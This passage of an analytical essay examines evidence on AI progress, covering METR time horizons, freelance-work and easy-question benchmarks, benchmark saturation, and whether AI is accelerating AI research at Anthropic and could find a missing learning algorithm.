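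The other reanalysis questions whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily with length elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If he is right, the straight line on METR's chart exaggerates some of the earlier progress, and recent doublings represent more improvement than some earlier ones.

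### Shorter horizons on real work

A more basic criticism is that the tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. He also objects that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers.

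For comparison, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates, from records of the company's own research, how often coding agents completed tasks for its researchers without help. The estimates cover two groups of tasks, treated here as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The last two rows below come from a rough fit of METR's type of curve to those estimates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
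| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Horizon at 50% reliability | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Horizon at 80% reliability | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this fit, the 50% horizon in October was around a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. It was still doubling about every five months, so performance on real work was also improving quickly. The gap exists partly because researchers who know a project well finish its tasks faster than outsiders would, so the same work counts as shorter when the company's own researchers are timed.

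The 80% row is much less certain because it extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data. But it is consistent with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November essay that found OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Agents completed hard tasks far more often, but did not become much more reliable on shorter ones.

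Results also varied by the kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

METR has begun testing work that requires judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the same article says METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar was presumably lower than usefulness. The ratings show a clear improvement, but a few graded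 exercises are not enough to establish a trend.

### Work that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects rather than invented tasks. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that people had already completed for money, including animations, architectural drawings, data analysis and small games. An agent receives the original brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

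When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Two models with similar scores on most other tests can therefore differ by a factor of two on this one. A project counts only if the whole deliverable is good enough, so a modest improvement in a model's weakest skill can turn many near misses into successes.

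Results on the index are some of the strongest evidence of practical breadth, because its freelance projects weren't designed to suit AI. But each project comes with a complete brief and ends when a file is delivered. The index leaves out jobs that depend on talking to a client or working in a team, where the worker has to find out what the client or team wants. Even a score of 100% wouldn't show whether an agent could learn one company's habits over six months.

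### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most benchmarks measure the hardest thing a model can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how dependably models do easy things. It has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models got 96–98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a group, their average fell to 86%. Given four tries, the same models could get every question right at least once, so they have the abilities but don't always use them.

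Some of the fall would occur even if mistakes happened at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. People make careless mistakes too, so a fair comparison with people would require them to answer the same questions repeatedly.

The choice of questions also affects the score. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if the failure would seem absurd to an ordinary person. Because the exam collects known weak spots, 97% probably understates how well models do on easy questions in general. But the filter doesn't guarantee that the questions are hard for AI. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time still has a 19% chance of at least one error in four tries, so some questions would pass the filter by luck alone.

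The types of error are more informative than the total scores. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text, because reasoning can't recover a detail that the model failed to extract from the image. LeCun's supporters can cite this as evidence that models trained mainly on text understand the visible world badly, but the results are equally consistent with too little training on such images.

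### How tests wear out

Researchers usually retire a test when models pass it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 expert questions because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, and it was intended as the last broad academic exam of its kind. The best early score on the full exam was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

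Replacing old tests with new ones made up mostly of things current models do badly distorts the picture of progress. AI looks weak at any given moment, then seems to improve dramatically within a year. Neither impression shows how broad its competence is. A fixed sample of ordinary work would measure that, but few people want to pay for a test that models mostly pass.

Expert questions are also hard to mark. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, in which 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A physicist who answered every question correctly would score about 84%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing mistakes. The reviewers chose questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may be lower in the rest of the exam.

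Once a test is famous, developers have a strong reason to train on similar questions, as ARC Prize believes happened with its grid puzzles. This is fair if the similar questions teach something useful, but the test was meant to sample a much larger field. If a developer trains on the 50 kinds of problem in an exam and ignores the other 950 in the field, the exam score can rise from 40% to 90% while average skill across the field rises by only 2.5 percentage points (50 points × 5%).

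### Telling a better learner from wider training

All the measures in this section can rise either because a model was trained on more kinds of work or because it got better at kinds it wasn't trained on. For example, two models might take an exam covering 100 kinds of work and each pass only the 40 they were trained on. If the first is then trained on 40 more, and the second becomes able to work out 40 of the other 60 without training on them, both scores go from 40% to 80%.

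If both models then tried 100 kinds of work that people devised after training ended, the first would pass none. The second should pass about 67, since it could work out two-thirds of the unfamiliar kinds before. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and an ordinary benchmark doesn't show where.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a task is new to a model, because they can't inspect its training data, which may include similar work. A better test would therefore measure how much a model improves with experience as well as how well it performs at the start. The invented scores below are for three models on the same unfamiliar job.

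| Worked examples provided | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 22% | 26% | 30% |
| New model with wider training | 60% | 62% | 66% | 70% |
| New model that learns better | 20% | 40% | 65% | 80% |

Wider training raises a model's score at every number of examples, while better learning makes the score rise faster as examples are added. A benchmark that provides no examples would put the second model far ahead and show no progress in the third, even though an employer would prefer the third after 20 examples. ARC-AGI-3 and the continual-learning benchmarks come closest to measuring how performance improves with examples, but ARC-AGI-3's games are small and the continual-learning benchmarks don't yet have published human scores.

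The test would also need to give the same examples and feedback to people who are equally new to the job. If models' scores rose as steeply as people's across many kinds of work, it would be hard to argue that models lack a general way of learning. If models' scores stayed flat, however high they started, broader training would better explain their success elsewhere.

Even if the line were steep, the cause would be unclear. Training on a great variety of tasks might itself teach a model to learn faster, as Amodei expects, and only developers can vary the training to find out. Outsiders could do the rest, but having three people attempt each of 50 week-long jobs would take 6,000 hours of skilled work. The results would be most useful for models that their developers might replace within a few months.

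## Whether AI could soon find a missing algorithm itself

AI developers replace their models every few months, and they increasingly use the current model to help build the next. Even if general AI needs a new algorithm, AI could therefore help researchers find it soon. Suppose researchers working at their past pace would take 12 years to find the algorithm, while everything else general AI requires would take 4 years in parallel. The algorithm would then delay general AI by 8 years, unless AI sped up the search.

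| Pace of the search | Years to find the algorithm | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 | 12 |
| Twice as fast throughout | 6 | 6 |
| Doubles every year | 3.6 | 4 |

In the last row, researchers do seven years' worth of work (1 + 2 + 4) in the first three years and the remaining five years' worth in the next five-eighths of a year. The algorithm is still necessary, but it is no longer the bottleneck, because finding it any sooner would not bring AGI forward.

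### Altman's bet

Sam Altman had something like this in mind when he made the 2026 remark that Marcus took as a concession. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that he was speaking to students. According to a reader's transcription under Marcus's article, he was asked which area of AI now resembled OpenAI in 2016, undervalued but able to "shoot out of nowhere". Altman answered with his bet on a new architecture as important as the transformer, and added that "you finally have models that are smart enough to help".

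Marcus contrasts this remark with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But in the later remark, Altman was suggesting where a newcomer might look for a big discovery, not listing what AGI requires. He did not claim to have found the architecture, and the quoted words are not evidence that models can help find it.

### Anthropic's faster progress

The most detailed evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 staff. Zvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Overall, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast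 as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If the pace of progress doubles and 80% of that doubling is due to AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8).

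Anthropic staff gave much higher figures for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, Anthropic would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast, because a researcher who finishes the coding in minutes may still have to wait days for an experiment.

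METR also warned that its index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI identified an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so a good idea from human researchers can also speed up progress for a while.

The case for an acceleration also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi acknowledges that someone looking only at the public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. METR examined only Anthropic, so its result doesn't show that the whole field has doubled its speed.

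ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing the redacted evidence could show competitors how to go faster. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look impressive. But METR concluded that the company's public report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The doubling is therefore fairly credible, though it is harder to judge from outside how much of it AI caused.

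Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions. McCandlish said AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Choosing experiments

To find a new algorithm, an AI system has to decide what to try as well as write the code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the first of these skills on eight research problems in areas such as choosing pretraining data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions without AI advice. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt was the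 standard for comparison.

The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

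The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' scores, doubled at a steady rate of once every 14.6 months. Recent models therefore reach a good result much sooner, but the best result they can reach has improved at the old pace. The trend in the best results is probably more relevant to finding a missing algorithm, because researchers who stop making progress too early may never find it.

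Models also benefited from clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the fall could be due to chance, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their scores. Still, researchers looking for a new learning algorithm would often have to work out for themselves whether they were making progress.

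TasteVal provides the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can pick a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. The sampling error is about ten percentage points, so Fable may have done little better than guessing.

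### Forecasts that moved by years

METR's findings immediately influenced the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

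The group's calculations give arrival dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Some extend recent trends in research skill or automation, while another uses only the runs of a larger model that match METR's findings. The group describes METR's report as its biggest single source of evidence, so the forecasts add little independent support for that report.

At the end of 2025, the same group had pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Even their most aggressive model at the time gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up they inferred from METR's report three months later. They were right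 to revise a model that had been so wrong, but its error is also a reason to doubt the new dates. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### More researchers, the same computers

A lab can't test every idea its researchers have. If it has enough spare compute for ten full-sized training runs a year, it can test ten ideas at full size or a thousand at 1% of that size. A million AI researchers would not increase the number of tests it could run, although they might choose better ideas to test.

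Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, labs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. A standard formula that gives the two inputs equal weight is:

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, output is the square root of the product of labour and compute. The table starts with both inputs at 1 and increases only labour.

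| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 0.5, adding labour can at most double research output. If σ is 1 or higher, there is no such limit, so a huge AI workforce could speed up research enormously on the same computers.

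Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two models of whether labour can substitute for compute. In their main model, the two were strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution (σ) was about 0, meaning that one could hardly replace the other.

The same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and a lab responds by using four times as much compute per researcher. That implies a σ of 2. But suppose the largest models have also grown fourfold, and a useful experiment has to grow with them. Each experiment then uses four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much relative to wages, yet each researcher runs as many as before. Since the higher price didn't change the ratio of experiments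 to researchers, σ is 0. The right estimate depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on research compute and wages.

The same problem arises within the researchers' work. In a July note from METR (2026), Thomas Kwa considered what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would mean. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and σ between coding and other work is 1, they get 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much done. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double their useful output, so much of the extra code would be of little use. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The 2.8 figure also measures only how much researchers get done, and progress would rise by less if their experiments had to wait for compute.

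*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of this literature, calls the evidence on compute mixed. It is more optimistic about diminishing returns, citing estimates by Ho and Whitfill that each doubling of research effort produces 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of software efficiency. At 1.5, twice the effort makes software 2.8 times as efficient. If AI did all the research, the same chips could then do 2.8 times as much of it, and progress would keep accelerating. However, Epoch AI points out that published estimates fall on both sides of 1, the point at which this feedback becomes self-sustaining. It also points out that the estimates leave out methods whose value depends on the scale of training.

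*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration in AI progress to sustain itself. Since the launch of coding agents, the increase has been around 9% per point, though it appears to be rising.

That 9% doesn't include the effect of choosing better experiments, which is the most direct answer to the compute argument. If AI can reach a result with half as many hours on a chip, the lab has in effect doubled its research compute. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that this could make progress self-sustaining under most of the assumptions they consider, provided AI runs the entire lab. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining under far fewer of those assumptions. The calculation also assumes that skill at small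 experiments improves as quickly as skill at large ones.

### Ideas that small experiments miss

The transformer gives a reason to doubt that assumption, since most of its advantage over the LSTM appeared only at large scale. Forty hours on an H100 allow very roughly 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of what the largest training runs use. A model could be excellent at research on that scale and still reject the most important idea it tested, because the idea's advantage might not show up in such small experiments.

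Researchers can reduce this risk by testing an idea at several sizes. For example, a new method might need 1.5 times as much compute as the old one in the smallest test and 1.2 times as much in a test ten times larger. If the trend continues, it will need 0.96 times as much in a test a hundred times larger than the smallest. A careful researcher could notice this trend while the new method still needed more compute than the old one. People rarely have time to test thousands of unpromising ideas this way, but AI systems doing research might.

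Larger computers would make such ideas easier to recognise, and Forethought argues that they may also make it possible to find ideas that nobody could have found before. If the missing algorithm is one of those, AI researchers might fail to find it with today's computers, no matter how many researchers there are.

### Optimising a method and inventing one

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for inventions by having Claude Fable 5 classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. The categories were tuning a known method, combining several known methods, changing part of one, and including a component that did not exist in the literature. None of the submissions contained a new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

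The human experts invented no new methods either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% changed part of one. Forty hours of chip time may be too little for attempts at invention to succeed, so the test is weak evidence that AI can't invent, though it provides no evidence that AI can. The compute multiplier rose rapidly because AI got better at working with known methods.

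Success in mathematics only partly fills this gap. The Riemann hypothesis was a precise statement, and a computer could check each step of the proof. Nobody can state in advance what a new learning paradigm looks like, but a lab could specify what it should achieve, such as learning an unfamiliar job from 20 examples and still being able to do it a year later. Thousands of AI researchers could then try to improve performance on that task.

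AI systems looking for a new algorithm might just keep improving the methods that already score best. Neural networks date from the 1950s but began to overtake other techniques only in the early 2010s, so a search that kept only the top-scoring method would have discarded them many times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the related possibility that AI will advance quickly at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement, and that the kinds where it lags will hold back the rest.

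Even then, people could supply the new direction and AI could do most of the other work. Tadepalli models research as a set of complementary tasks, in which the tasks only people can do limit progress. If those tasks took 5% of the time and AI did everything else instantly, research would go 20 times as fast, as long as compute wasn't the limit. Sutton, LeCun and others already have candidate ideas, so AI's help in developing and testing them could matter more than its ability to invent new ones.

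Few AI-found improvements to training are publicly documented. Dubach describes one by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best. It sped up part of the Gemini model by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%, so that part had probably taken only about 5% of the time. The saving is useful, but it came from making existing calculations faster and did not change how the model learns.

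Labs may have found more than they have published. Anthropic gave METR internal documents about autonomous research contributions, and the public can't read them. A company whose AI had discovered a much better learning algorithm would have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret. Outsiders might first notice the algorithm when a released model needed far less experience than earlier ones to learn a new job.
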